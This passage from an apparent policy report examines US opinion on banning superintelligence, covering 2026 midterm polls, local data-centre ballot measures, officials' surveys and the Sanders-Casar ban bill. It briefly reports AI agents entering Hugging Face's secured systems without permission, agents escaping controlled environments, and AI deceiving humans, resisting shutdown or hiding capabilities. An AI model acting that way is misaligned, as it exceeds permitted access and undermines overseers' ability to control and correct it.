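Politicians noticed too. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that he announced in 2026 that the state would stop issuing new data centre permits. He then lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who wanted a moratorium on data centre construction and told voters that his pause existed "in name only".

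But most voters still cared more about other issues. A Marquette University poll found strong opposition to data centres among Wisconsin voters, but they ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. In the AP's midterm voter poll of about 80,000 people, most named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

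### The exit poll behind the 56%

The 56% figure comes from an NBC News exit poll. It combines the 23% of voters who said the issue was "crucial" to their vote for Congress with the 33% who called it a "major" factor.

Reports disagree about which issue voters were rating. Nazzaro and Frazin write that it was "data centers". Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) both give the issue as "AI and data centers". CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters. The CBS wording deserves some weight because CBS was describing its own exit poll, while the others were describing NBC's. If CBS is right, the question was about data centers rather than AI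 in general, and a voter who had never heard of superintelligence could easily have answered "crucial".

NBC and CBS were most likely reporting the same interviews, so CBS's "over half" doesn't confirm NBC's 56%. In 2025, the research firm SSRS ran a single voter poll that all the national news networks and the Associated Press used, according to SSRS (2025). It also conducted the 2026 poll for several news outlets, with a margin of error of 0.6 points for the full sample, according to NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026).

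A voter can also count several issues as major factors. Majorities of young voters, Latinos and women said the cost of living was crucial to their vote, according to CBS News (2026), which called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump". To estimate how many people might have switched their vote over data centres, the 23% who called the issue crucial is a better guide than the 56%, but is probably still too high, since many of them would have voted the same way regardless.

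In the same NBC poll, 76% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Even if everyone who called the issue crucial was an opponent, only about 30% of opponents called it crucial. Data centres are already visible and superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so a ban on it was probably crucial to an even smaller share of its supporters.

Party loyalty was often stronger than opposition to data centres. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

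There is some evidence that opposition to data centres helped Democrats. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), survey researchers report polling 1,000 adults in August 2026. Of those who opposed data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Most of that gap could reflect Democrats being more likely to oppose data centres, but opponents were still more likely to favour Democrats after the researchers took party, ideology and demographics into account.

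This doesn't prove that opposition to data centres won votes. Many Democratic candidates campaigned against them, and some voters may have liked the candidate first and then adopted the candidate's opinion, a common response to elite cues.

### How many ballot measures passed?

On 3 November, voters in ten states favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local measures, according to the best count, National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which appeared after officials had counted votes on all 41. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) covers the year up to 13 November and reports that 46 of 47 measures went against data centres. The two tallies are consistent if voters also chose limits in all six earlier contests.

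Other reports give different numbers for a few reasons:

- Some came too early. On the morning after the election, Engadget reported that 33 restrictive measures had passed, but five places had not yet published any results.
- Trackers disagree about what counts as a data centre measure. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) gives a consultancy's total of 44 measures passed and one defeated. Ballotpedia includes a measure in Port Washington, Wisconsin, that requires voters to approve certain large tax districts and applies to any sort of development.
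- A defeated measure can be a defeat for data centres. In one community, voters refused to open public land to them. This was presumably Boulder City, Nevada, where the question on the ballot was whether to allow them. So it isn't quite right to say that 40 measures "passed".

The industry's only win on 3 November was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people, where voters rejected a proposal to require public hearings on large industrial projects. The mayor and the local chamber of commerce had opposed the proposal, and a councillor warned that the developer might remove its site from the town, which would then lose the tax revenue, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

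The industry won again on 1 December, when voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre already under construction (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). The bonds were on the ballot as two measures, which brings the total for the year to 49, with 46 against data centres and three in favour. Hollis, Maine, votes on a 180-day moratorium on 8 December, and Mandan, North Dakota, votes a week later on whether to prohibit large data centres.

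Few of these measures ban data centres outright, despite headlines such as The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). The article counts at least six places that voted for a ban, including Urbana and Hubbard in Ohio, where it won 76% and 77% of the vote. The most common measure was a cap on electricity demand, typically 25 megawatts, which permits an ordinary data centre but excludes the huge ones that AI companies want. Other towns required public hearings (Javaid, *From data centers to abortion, voters decided on a range of ballot*, 2026). One Kansas measure applies for ten years to data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

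Across all the measures, 77% of voters sided against data centres, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), even though campaigners say industry groups outspent them by about 100 to 1. That is almost the same as the 76% of voters nationwide who would oppose a data centre in their own community. Results like these would normally be a poor guide to national opinion, because citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, so towns where residents were already angry were more likely to hold a vote.

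### Why a vote on data centres is not a vote on superintelligence

In the August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed data centres in their community. When the researchers asked people to explain why in their own words, 28% mentioned harm to the environment, 15% mentioned quality of life, including noise, and 10% mentioned electricity or water bills. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI and its industry, including one person who wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", a demand close to FLI's conditional ban.

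A resident of Mandan who is worried about her electricity bill can vote in December to keep a large data centre out. If the company then builds in another state, she gets what she wanted. A neighbour who votes the same way because he is afraid of superintelligence gains almost nothing, because the company can train the same AI system there. He needs a national law, and probably an international one.

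People can also want a data centre while opposing superintelligence. The developer of the Clarksville project has agreed to make payments in lieu of taxes, and a voter there could welcome that money and still support the Sanders and Casar bill.

Opinions on the two issues are still related. CBS News found that a majority of voters expect AI to do more harm than good, and that these voters oppose data centres in their community, while those who expect AI to help society are more open to them. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, argued after the election that data centres represent people's fear of losing their jobs to AI. A data centre is one of the few parts of the AI industry that a town can vote on, so some people probably used these measures to object to AI as a whole. But this doesn't show whether they would accept the drawbacks of a ban.

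### Has support for a ban been tested at the polls?

The midterms did not test public support for prohibiting superintelligence. All 41 ballot measures on 3 November were local and concerned matters a town can control, such as land, water and electricity. Voters in some races elected people who want a ban or a pause, including Abdul El-Sayed, senator-elect from Michigan, and William Lawrence, who won a House seat in the same state. But Lawrence campaigned mainly against local data centres, and both men are Democrats who won in a very good year for their party.

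To find out whether El-Sayed's and Lawrence's positions on AI helped them, we would need to compare them with Democrats who ran in similar places without calling for a ban or a pause. If they did better, that would be some evidence that the position wins votes. If they did about the same, supporting a ban may at least be safe. But two candidates are too few for either conclusion, and a Republican who ran on a ban in a conservative district would be more informative than another Democrat.

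The midterms do show that supporting data centres can be risky. In a Pew survey that FOX 2 Detroit cites, 58% of adults said they disliked politicians who supported building data centres nearby. In Ohio, which Trump had carried three times, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him by 50% to 45%. Senators could reasonably respond by opposing tax breaks for data centres, but they have no comparable reason to think that voters will punish them for ignoring a bill on superintelligence.

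A statewide ballot measure on superintelligence would be a better test, because opponents could make their case and people would vote on the ban itself, but it would be hard to arrange. Ohio campaigners needed 413,487 valid signatures to put a statewide limit on data centres to voters in 2026. Their measure did not qualify, even though Ohio passed more local restrictions than any other state.

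## What do legislators and officials say when they are surveyed?

American officials mostly favour some regulation of AI, and one group of national security practitioners expects superintelligence by about 2038. But no one seems to have published a survey on whether members of Congress, their staff or senior officials would ban superintelligence. The evidence on decision-makers comes from a few small surveys, mostly about milder measures.

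### National security practitioners

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant survey. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, ran it with help from the Forecasting Research Institute between 30 April and 15 July 2026. IST sent 350 invitations, offered $150 for a completed questionnaire and received 111 responses (about 32%).

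Of the 111 respondents, 87% had worked for the US government, some as under secretaries or generals. Only 17% of those, about 16 people, had ever worked in Congress, even as staff. IST recruited through its own contacts and their suggestions, so the sample probably contains too many people who already thought AI was important. FLI, which campaigns for a ban, supported the project.

The median respondent expected AI with human-level intelligence in all domains by 2032 and superintelligence by 2038. For superintelligence, IST asked about AI that significantly surpasses humans in every domain, which is a high bar. Twenty people said AI would never reach it. Most respondents expected superintelligence, so disbelief in it can't be their reason for resisting a ban.

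They were less sure that it would be dangerous. The median respondent put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33%, and the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that the lead author said at the launch that respondents were "very confident" this would happen. But a median of 33% means that at least half of them thought it probably wouldn't.

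IST's survey asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, and how much catastrophic risk society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI. Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave usable answers to both questions. Of those, 61% put the risk at or above their own limit, with 45% putting it in a higher range than their limit and 16% in the same range. So only about 25 of the 111 respondents clearly thought that AI was too risky by their own standard, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues are wrong to say in one heading that "most experts" did.

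The published results include nothing on banning or pausing superintelligence. They do show a lot of support for forbidding particular uses of AI:

- 96% said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- 70% would forbid AI to start military actions that could escalate a conflict between states.
- 56% would forbid AI to kill without human authorisation.

A general could agree with all three and still want the United States to build superintelligence before China does.

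The question closest to a ban was about which kind of AI should be developers' priority. Only 10% chose systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what campaigners fear. The other three combinations of generality and autonomy got between 22% and 28% each. But someone who would rather developers worked on narrow tools for finding software flaws doesn't necessarily want to ban general-purpose, highly autonomous systems.

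Some respondents would probably object to any bill on superintelligence, however worried they were. One wrote, "I don't think AGI/ASI are useful constructs to inform policy," referring to human-level AI and superintelligence.

The survey closed just before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The lead author said she was sure such incidents would have influenced the results, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*. She is probably right, but nobody has repeated the survey.

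### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

An older survey shows local US officials changing their minds about AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025).

Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two survey waves. With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than 6 points. Democrats supported regulation more strongly than Republicans, but Republicans moved towards majority support. ChatGPT may not explain all of the change, since FLI also published its pause letter in 2023 and there was much more news about AI that year.

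Majorities of the local officials surveyed favoured policies on data privacy, unemployment caused by AI, and the safety and fairness of AI systems. These policies govern how companies treat data, workers and customers, but don't limit how capable AI can become. Local officials couldn't ban superintelligence themselves, though some will go on to state legislatures or Congress.

Hatz and colleagues knew of only one earlier survey of American policymakers about AI. In it, Horowitz and Kahn asked 690 local officials about adopting technologies such as self-driving cars and autonomous surgery. Researchers have studied AI experts' opinions much more often.

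### State legislators

In December 2021, researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators about AI policy, and 129 offices (about 2%) took part. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff report in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that 65% of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Almost all respondents (96%) supported "careful management" of AI.

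Support fell when the question became more specific, as it does in public polls. Only 45% would support a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, even though this was the second most popular law on the list. Formal government regulation was favored by 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred less formal oversight.

Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators. Correcting for that raises support for formal regulation only from about 48% to 51%. A bigger worry is that the 2% who replied may have been unusually interested in AI.

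Legislators' votes followed a similar pattern. In 2019, the Illinois legislature passed a bill with bipartisan support that required employers to tell job applicants when AI would review their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race, even though the amendment had no enforcement mechanism. A ban on developing a technology would be much stronger than either measure.

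In a more recent anonymous poll, conducted in March 2026, 38% of the 40 Ohio General Assembly members who responded were undecided on whether government should use AI more, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). Among Democrats, 73% preferred federal regulation of AI, compared with 28% of Republicans. This gap is based on few people. The percentages fit 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, which would mean that 11 Democrats and 7 Republicans preferred federal regulation. The question was also partly about states' rights, since a Republican who wants Ohio to regulate AI strictly would count against federal regulation.

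### Congressional staff

Congressional aides draft bills and advise members on how to vote, so their opinions matter. HillFaith's *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of aides who answered a survey in early 2026 wanted a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules on AI. The press release from HillFaith, a Christian ministry to congressional staff, gives no sample size. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports almost identical support among Republican aides (57.5%) and Democratic aides (57%).

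The pollster had already called the combination reasonable, which makes it hard to object to. The result may show that aides don't want Congress to block state AI laws, but it doesn't show how strict they think those laws should be.

Punchbowl News, which covers Congress, also surveys senior aides. Its *Lawmakers want Congress to lead on AI regulation* reports that most lawmakers hold this view, but the respondents were staff. In an older Punchbowl survey, 13% of aides expected Congress to pass AI regulation that year, while 82% expected it to renew the law governing the Federal Aviation Administration. An aide who personally supported a ban might still not spend time on one if she expected it to fail.

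All these surveys predate September 2026, when dozens of lawmakers in both parties began promoting proposals to regulate AI models, according to the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Members of Congress may now be more worried than the surveys suggest.

### How do their answers compare with the public's?

None of these surveys shared a question with a public poll conducted in the same weeks. Jacobson and colleagues reused many questions from an earlier study of public and expert opinion, but people's views of AI have changed a lot since that study. The table compares the officials' answers with the nearest recent public polls, including the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Government Technology gives that poll's figures by party.

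| Subject | Officials | Public | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety or speed | 32% favour safety, 29% speed, 38% a balance | 73% favour safety, 23% staying ahead | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues; The Straits Times |
| International agreements | 61% for arms control on AI weapons, 10% against | 51% for coordinating with other countries on AI, 49% for acting independently | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues; Fox News |
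| Checks on AI products | 45% would make companies assess the risks of some products | 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats would require a government test for AI that makes decisions | Jacobson and colleagues; Government Technology |
| Banning superintelligence | No survey found | 68% for the Sanders and Casar bill, 25% against | Common Dreams |

The first row is the best evidence of a gap in opinion. IST's respondents could choose a balanced approach and the public couldn't, which explains some of the difference. But even if every practitioner who chose balance had picked safety instead, the total for safety would be 70%, slightly below the public's 73%. If they had split evenly, it would be 51%. The summer's hacking incidents can't explain the difference, because about 80% of voters already preferred careful development in December 2025.

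Practitioners may support international agreements more than the public does. Americans were almost evenly split on coordinating with other countries, with six in ten Democrats in favour and six in ten Republicans preferring to act independently. The questions differ, though. Arms control agreements on weapons are familiar to people who have worked at the Pentagon, and the University of Maryland found that majorities of both parties supported a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. The practitioners also doubted how well agreements work. When they rated ways to prevent an AI catastrophe, international coordination came last, with 44% considering it effective, compared with about three-quarters for testing AI models.

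State legislators look much less supportive of product checks than the public, but they were surveyed before ChatGPT was released. If their support had since risen by 18 points, as local officials' support for regulation did, it would be 63%, still well below the public figures.

### Could education and demographics explain the gap?

Officials tend to be older and better educated than the public, and only 31% of state legislators are women. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer examined how much such demographic differences matter. He combined 162 comparisons from experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and analysed 43 years of foreign policy surveys of both groups.

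Kertzer found that elites and the public respond to experiments more similarly than political scientists tend to assume. Many of the gaps between their opinions also shrink after controlling for characteristics such as education, age and sex. For example, a diplomat and a shop assistant may disagree about trade more because of their education than because of their jobs.

This could apply to AI, but party membership, at least, explains very little. According to Common Dreams, 72% of Democratic and 63% of Republican voters supported the Sanders and Casar bill. If members of an evenly divided Congress shared the views of their own party's voters, about two-thirds of them would support it.

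Almost all members of Congress have a degree, compared with roughly four in ten adults. For education alone to explain why support is 68% among voters but 50% in Congress, about 50% of graduates and 80% of everyone else would have to support the bill. The little evidence available doesn't suggest this, since the people who scored highest on FLI's imperfect knowledge test were more supportive of at least a conditional ban than those who scored lowest.

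Kertzer compared elites' and citizens' answers to the same questions, but the gap on superintelligence is mostly between what voters tell pollsters and what legislators do in public. Demographic adjustment also can't correct for this difference. A voter can support a ban without any consequences, whereas a senator who co-sponsors one has to defend it to donors, colleagues and journalists. Voters might be more hesitant if they had to do the same, and more senators might say yes if they could answer anonymously.

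### What a matched survey would need to ask

A good survey would put the same questions to officials and the public in the same weeks, with the same definition of superintelligence. It would also record everyone's age, sex, education and party, so that researchers could make Kertzer's adjustments. These questions would be the most useful:

1. Which do you most favour: a permanent ban on superintelligence, a conditional ban, a pause, a slowdown, safety rules or no new rules?
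2. Would you support an American ban if China refused to adopt one?
3. If you are a legislator, would you vote for a ban, and would you co-sponsor it? If you are a voter, would you change your vote over it?
4. What percentage of voters in your district do you think would support a ban?

The third question would distinguish officials who only agree in private from those who are willing to act. The fourth would help identify legislators who oppose a ban because they don't realise their voters support it. Reports from lobbying meetings can't replace such a survey, because advocates mostly hear from the officials who agree to see them.

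Getting enough answers would be difficult. At the 2% response rate of the state legislators' survey, emailing all 535 members of Congress would produce about nine replies. There are about 12,000 congressional aides, but their average age is 27 and they may not share their bosses' views. State legislators may be the most practical group to survey. Another 130 replies from them would give a margin of error of about 9 points, which is small enough to tell whether support for a ban was closer to 68% or 40%, but too large to distinguish 68% from 60%.

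## What has happened to ban proposals in Washington?

Nobody has published a survey of Congress on a ban, so the best evidence of members' views is the bills they sponsor or cosponsor. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026, and all the congressional supporters named in news reports are on the left. Bills that would only regulate advanced AI have sponsors from both parties, but Congress hasn't passed those either. Donald Trump has promised to "encourage" superintelligence, though he may have meant AI in general.

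### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders first targeted data centres, introducing a bill in March 2026 to halt the construction of new ones until Congress had passed laws protecting the public from AI. The U.S. Senate (2026) text lists him as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Commerce Committee. Even then, he was worried about more than electricity costs. The first finding in a draft of the bill, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), cites warnings about the "catastrophic consequences" of unchecked AI.

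On 3 September Bernie Sanders announced that he would seek a permanent ban on superintelligence. He was the first prominent American politician to do so, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Casar released their bill on 23 September. It is now S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

The bill counts AI as superintelligence if it either surpasses humans in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. The sponsors' press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, gives overthrowing the federal government as an example of the second condition. A system that could design a devastating virus would qualify even if it were bad at everything else, and so would a harmless system that was better than people at most things.

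The release doesn't specify which people an AI would have to outperform for the ban to apply. If the standard is an average adult, a company could already be close to breaking the law, because AI can write working software and translate a contract into Japanese, and an average adult can't. If it is the best human in each field, the ban would apply much later. Unless the law settled the question, a court or regulator would have to decide.

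The law firm Crowell & Moring describes the bill differently than its sponsors do. It says the bill defines superintelligence by abilities such as speeding up AI research, entering secured systems without permission and continuing to run when a human tries to shut it down. The firm has probably confused superintelligence with its "precursor characteristics", which the bill also bans. It also says the bill bars the "release" of superintelligence, whereas the sponsors would ban developing it at all. A company forbidden only to release a superintelligence could still build one and use it privately.

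### Precursors and the pause

The ban on precursors could affect AI companies sooner than the ban on superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that precursor characteristics include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions.

Some existing AI systems may already have at least one of the bill's precursor characteristics. FLI's poll presented AI's ability to deceive humans as a fact, and OpenAI agents entered Hugging Face's secured systems without permission in July. Whether the bill would outlaw such systems immediately depends on whether a single precursor characteristic is enough.

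Casar seems to want the bill to have an immediate effect. He said in the press release that it would "immediately halt" some dangerous capabilities, including AI developing new AI in place of humans. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he told reporters at the launch that it was critical for the bill to target this process, known as recursive self-improvement. Anthropic, OpenAI and their competitors already use AI to help build their next models, so the bill's effect would depend heavily on how much human involvement it required.

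Companies might be able to keep a model if they removed its dangerous capabilities under the supervision of a new federal department. That could work for knowledge of how to make nerve gas. Removing the ability to deceive would be much harder, because a model that had learned to hide that ability would look the same as one that had lost it.

Separately, the bill would pause the development of AI systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations until the department has set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and he was enthusiastic about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs". A small model built to predict how proteins fold could fall below the threshold, so a laboratory could keep training it. A large general-purpose model would probably exceed the threshold and be paused, even if a hospital wanted to use it for the same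 research.

A threshold based on computing power is easy to check but can miss what people worry about. The pause would not cover a small model that was unusually good at hacking, although the ban on precursors might.

### The new department, penalties and foreign policy

The Department of Artificial Intelligence would be a cabinet-level agency with a board of scientific advisers. Developers would have to submit plans to the department before building an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one to the public. It would monitor the most capable systems at every stage, and if somebody built a superintelligence anyway, the department would supervise its destruction.

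(One summary, ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists "shutdown commands" among the risky capabilities that the department would eliminate. The sponsors want the opposite. They would remove an AI system's ability to *ignore* shutdown commands.)

The president would choose the head of this department, with the Senate's approval. So a president who disliked the law could appoint someone to write lenient rules quickly, which would end the pause. The permanent ban would remain, but the same appointee would strongly influence which systems counted as superintelligent. Sanders and Casar want scientists to develop the rules, but the scientists would only advise.

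People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means being dissolved. These penalties are harsh for a crime defined so vaguely. An engineer can be fairly sure whether she is building a nuclear weapon, but she may not know whether a model will exceed human performance "across most domains" until she has trained it.

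The bill would also make it American policy to prevent superintelligence everywhere, through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. But the domestic ban and pause would not depend on other countries agreeing. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

### Who has backed the ban?

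The three members of Congress most closely associated with the bill are Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats; Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus; and Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who has co-sponsored it. Roll Call's report on the launch names no Republican supporter. FLI's call for a prohibition a year earlier had broader political support, with signatories including the conservatives Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck.

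Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Their endorsements help the sponsors answer the charge that only people who don't understand AI want to ban it, but they don't show what most of their colleagues think.

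Some people who worry about superintelligence did not endorse the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" but that "a more measured approach is necessary". He had supported another strong measure three weeks earlier, when he called for Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to agree to an enforceable deal to end "reckless competition" over AI.

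### How did congressional leaders respond?

Republicans controlled both chambers in September, and the Los Angeles Times gave the bill "long odds" because lawmakers had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. According to ExecutiveGov, ten House members from both parties had urged House leaders earlier that month to speed up pending AI oversight bills, citing cases in which AI agents had escaped controlled environments.

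Roll Call's report quotes no party leader from either chamber on the ban. This may only mean that leaders didn't expect to vote on it. Party leaders ignore most bills, including ones they mildly like, and condemning this one would have risked annoying the two-thirds of voters who supported it in a Data for Progress poll.

Sanders and Casar said the bill should be a top priority for Democrats if they won Congress in November. This message was presumably meant for Democratic leaders, who would decide whether to make it one. The Los Angeles Times reported that potential Democratic presidential candidates for 2028 had also rushed to release AI proposals, including Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, who announced a plan to regulate AI the day before the ban's launch.

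### What is the Trump administration's position?

The day before Sanders and Casar released their bill, Trump said of superintelligence at the UN General Assembly, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." He also repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described its development as a race that the United States was winning against China.

Taken literally, this is a promise to help build what the bill would ban. But in the same speech, Trump renamed AI "super intelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it "sound fake". Common Dreams concluded that he didn't know superintelligence already had a specific meaning. If so, he was promising to encourage AI as a whole, and we can't tell what he thinks about a machine that surpasses humans at almost everything.

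The ambiguity makes little difference to the bill's chances. Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of existing AI, even from Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run leading AI companies, so he is unlikely to sign a law that could dissolve those companies. The ambiguity matters more to advocates, because Trump may be easier to persuade if he has confused two ideas than if he has considered a ban and rejected it.

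The administration favours some oversight, as long as it is voluntary. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary process for developers to share their most advanced models with the government before public release. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". Neither the order nor the accord limits how capable AI can become.

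These arrangements could still help a future regulator, because officials who have spent a year testing unreleased models would be better prepared to judge whether one had crossed a legal limit. But the arrangements could also make a law less likely if legislators come to believe that companies are already being careful enough.

### Milder bills

The ban is one of many AI bills in Congress. The table shows the main federal bills on dangerous AI, ordered by how early each would let the government stop a system.

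| Bill | Lead sponsor | When could the government act? | Known support | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Before anyone builds a superintelligence | Khanna has co-sponsored it | Roll Call; Crowell & Moring |
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican) | When a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | 11 co-sponsors from both parties | Crowell & Moring |
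| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | When a system causes certain catastrophic incidents | Sponsors from both parties | Crowell & Moring; Office of Congressman Ted Lieu |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) | It would set security standards for using AI agents | Gottheimer co-chairs a House commission on AI | Crowell & Moring |

If a company began training a model in 2028 and expected it to be superintelligent, the ban would make its executives criminals. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would let the company continue but require it to assess the model's safety, report incidents and accept independent audits. If the secretary of commerce found an imminent risk of catastrophe, he could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the company to be able to turn the model off, and the secretary of homeland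 security could order it to do so once the model had caused a catastrophe of a kind the law covers.

Anyone who thinks a superintelligence would resist being turned off will think the AI Kill Switch Act intervenes far too late. The FRONTIER Act is stronger than its reputation might suggest, because an official could use it to stop a single dangerous project before release. But the official would have to recognise the danger in time and be willing to act, and a secretary of commerce serving a president who has promised not to rein in AI might well do neither.

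The bill that comes closest to connecting the two approaches is an older one, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced in September 2025. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists co-sponsors from Connecticut and Tennessee, whose senators belong to opposite parties. The bill would set up a federal programme to test advanced AI systems. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the programme would help Congress work out whether AI might become superintelligent or escape human control. If superintelligence seemed likely, the programme would also develop options for "preventing or managing" it, including "potential nationalization".

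A Republican senator has proposed that the government consider a drastic step, taking over AI companies to stop superintelligence, but his bill would leave that decision for later. A senator who isn't sure that superintelligence is possible can vote for tests, whereas voting for the Sanders and Casar bill means making a permanent decision now.

Hawley's bill also covers fewer systems than the pause would. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the threshold for the pause. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but only Congress could approve it. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. A company investing tens of billions could treat that as an ordinary expense, while few engineers would dismiss the prospect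 of 20 years in prison.

### Do the milder bills have much more support?

The milder bills have broader support, but still not much. Twelve of the 435 House members, including Obernolte, sponsor or co-sponsor the FRONTIER Act. Hawley's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day he introduced it, and LegisLetter lists only one of the committee's 28 members as a co-sponsor.

Congress hasn't passed any of the alternatives to a ban, though we would expect it to have passed one if members objected only to a ban. Most voters want safety rules too, and by larger margins than they want a ban, so part of the gap between voters and Congress has nothing to do with prohibition.

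Republicans lead two of the milder bills and share the lead on a third, whereas the known sponsors of the ban are two Democrats and Sanders. This suggests that asking for less makes it easier to attract Republicans. But the bills also differ in who wrote them, and Republicans may be unwilling to join Sanders, the country's best-known socialist, on any bill. We don't know how many would co-sponsor a ban that Hawley had written.

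Timing may also have hurt the ban. Obernolte introduced his bill in June, and it had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring. Sanders and Casar introduced their ban six weeks before an election, when many members were at home campaigning.

Bills about the local effects of data centres have gone further than ban proposals. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would change federal permitting and protect households from higher electricity costs caused by data centres. The bill still needed a final vote.

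### After the midterms

Democrats will control both chambers when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Any of these bills that hasn't become law by then will lapse, including the ban. The ban's supporters will have to reintroduce it and look for co-sponsors again.

Yassamin Ansari has called for a ban on "day 1". Her party is unlikely to do more that day than reintroduce the bill. Committee chairs will then decide whether to hold hearings on it, and party leaders will decide whether it gets a vote. Even if it passed, Trump could veto it.

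The new Congress will have at least one more senator who wants a ban. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, has proposed a framework that builds on the Sanders and Casar bill. It would ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, set up an independent AI safety agency and require companies to report security breaches. An independent agency might avoid one weakness of the Sanders and Casar bill, because a president usually has less control over one than over a cabinet department.

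Khanna is preparing a different bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. It would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place, according to news reports cited by Crowell & Moring. Employees who released unauthorised systems or disabled safeguards could face criminal penalties. The bill would also make it a crime to deploy AI that destroys civilian populations.

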